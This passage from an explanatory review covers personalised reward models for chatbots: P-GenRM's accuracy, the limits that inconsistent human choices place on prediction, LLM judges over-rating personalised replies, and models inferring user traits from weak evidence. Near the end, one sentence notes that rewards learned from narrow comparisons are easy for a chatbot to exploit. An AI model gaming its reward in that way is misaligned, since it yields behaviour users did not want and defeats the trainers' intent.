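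It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from personalisation. P-GenRM generates written reasoning before it scores an answer and the shared model does not, so P-GenRM might score answers more accurately even without any information about the user. There is no comparison with a version of P-GenRM trained in the same way but without user history. In the closest test, scoring answers with the preferences of eight similar users instead of the user's own lowered accuracy to 57.7% on PRISM and 66.9% on Chatbot Arena, which suggests that a person's own comparisons matter. Averaging 16 scoring schemes for the user with eight from similar users gave the best results, 68.1% and 75.9%.

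Other models also take comparisons as input without fitting new weights, and a simple one can be wrong however many comparisons it is given. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* analyses a single-layer model that averages a person's choices and multiplies the result by fixed numbers. If tea counts as +1 and coffee as −1, a utility gap of 1 in favour of tea gives an average choice of 0.46, and a gap of 4 gives 0.96. The second gap is four times as large as the first but its average is only about twice as large, so no single multiplier recovers both. A model that used the logit rule could recover either gap from the same data. To address this, the paper proposes recording how long people take to choose, because they tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference.

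### How accurate could any model be?

A person's inconsistency limits how accurately any model can predict her choices. The evaluations by Eldagla, Cai and Zhang, Lin and their colleagues all score models against choices that users made once, without measuring how often users would choose the same answer again. We therefore don't know how far 65% accuracy is from the best possible result.

Asking people the same questions twice would narrow this down. In the kidney experiments, people contradicted themselves about 20% of the time on hard questions. If every comparison were equally uncertain, that rate would mean people gave their usual answer 89% of the time, and no model could beat 89%. If people were certain about 60% of comparisons and chose at random on the rest, the rate would be the same but the limit would be 80%. Either way, today's models would have plenty of room to improve. But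 if people contradicted themselves 40% of the time when comparing chatbot answers, the limit would be between 60% and 72%, and a model that scored 65% could already be close to that limit.

Accuracy can also miss differences between people. Knowing each person's tea rate raises accuracy from 70% to 78% in the lopsided office, but leaves it at 70% in the mixed office, where tea is the best guess for everyone. The personal part of a model improves accuracy only when it moves a forecast across 50%, so Eldagla and colleagues' result is compatible with people who differ a good deal in how strongly they prefer the same answers. Scoring the predicted probabilities as well as the predicted winner would help detect such differences.

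### Do people like the personalised answers?

Zhang, Lin and colleagues used P-GenRM's scores to train a small chatbot to give better personalised answers. Three language models rated its answers 3.35 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.16 for a chatbot almost nine times its size that had no such training.

Language models may be too generous as judges of personalisation. In Zhang, Liu and August (2026), *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, five language models wrote one generic and one personalised reply to each request. For the personalised reply, they received facts about the user that human annotators had judged relevant. Three annotators compared the replies and rated 54.6% of the personalised ones equal to or worse than the generic ones. For the best models, the average rating slightly favoured the personalised reply. All the language models that judged the same replies gave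 the personalised ones higher ratings than the humans did.

The researchers then trained reward models to predict the human ratings, but the predictions correlated with the ratings at only about 0.3. One annotator's ratings would predict another's about as well, since the annotators' ratings correlated with each other at 0.325. But averaging several people's ratings removes some of the noise. By the Spearman-Brown formula, an average of three such raters has a reliability of 0.59, and a perfect model of what the raters have in common would correlate with that average at about 0.77. If the reward models were predicting such averages, disagreement between annotators explains only part of their poor result.

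More importantly, the annotators were judging replies written for somebody else. Someone who likes short answers may like a reply that a stranger finds abrupt. The study shows that personalised replies don't reliably impress other people, but only the users could say whether the replies suited them.

### When a system acts on noise

Suppose a drinks machine in the mixed office records one choice from each person and pours that drink from then on. It is right 66% of the time, compared with 70% if it had poured tea for everyone. The difference comes from the 30% of people who happened to choose coffee that morning, because on an average day 57% of them would rather have tea.

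Chatbots make the same kind of mistake. Zhang, Liu and August asked annotators to check facts that a language model had inferred about users from their conversations. A single translation request led the model to infer that the user was learning French, and a fictional cover letter led it to infer that the user had five years of marketing experience. Among the inferences that annotators found uncertain, 54% attributed a lasting trait to the user based on weak evidence. Models also overused the inferred facts, selecting 40 to 60% of them for a given new request when annotators thought about 20% were relevant.

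Training can turn a small error in a personal reward into a large change in behaviour, as it can with a shared reward. Cai and colleagues warn that rewards learned from a few narrow comparisons are especially easy for a chatbot to exploit.

Checking an inference before using it helps. When Zhang, Liu and August used a small trained model to flag unsupported facts and sent these back for revision, the share of facts that annotators accepted rose from 58% to over 90% in a test of 250. A developer can check a personal reward model by holding back some of each person's comparisons and using the personal weights only if they predict those comparisons better than the population weights do. The held-back comparisons are noisy too, so this check needs more of them than most people have given, and the population weights are the safer choice until there are enough.
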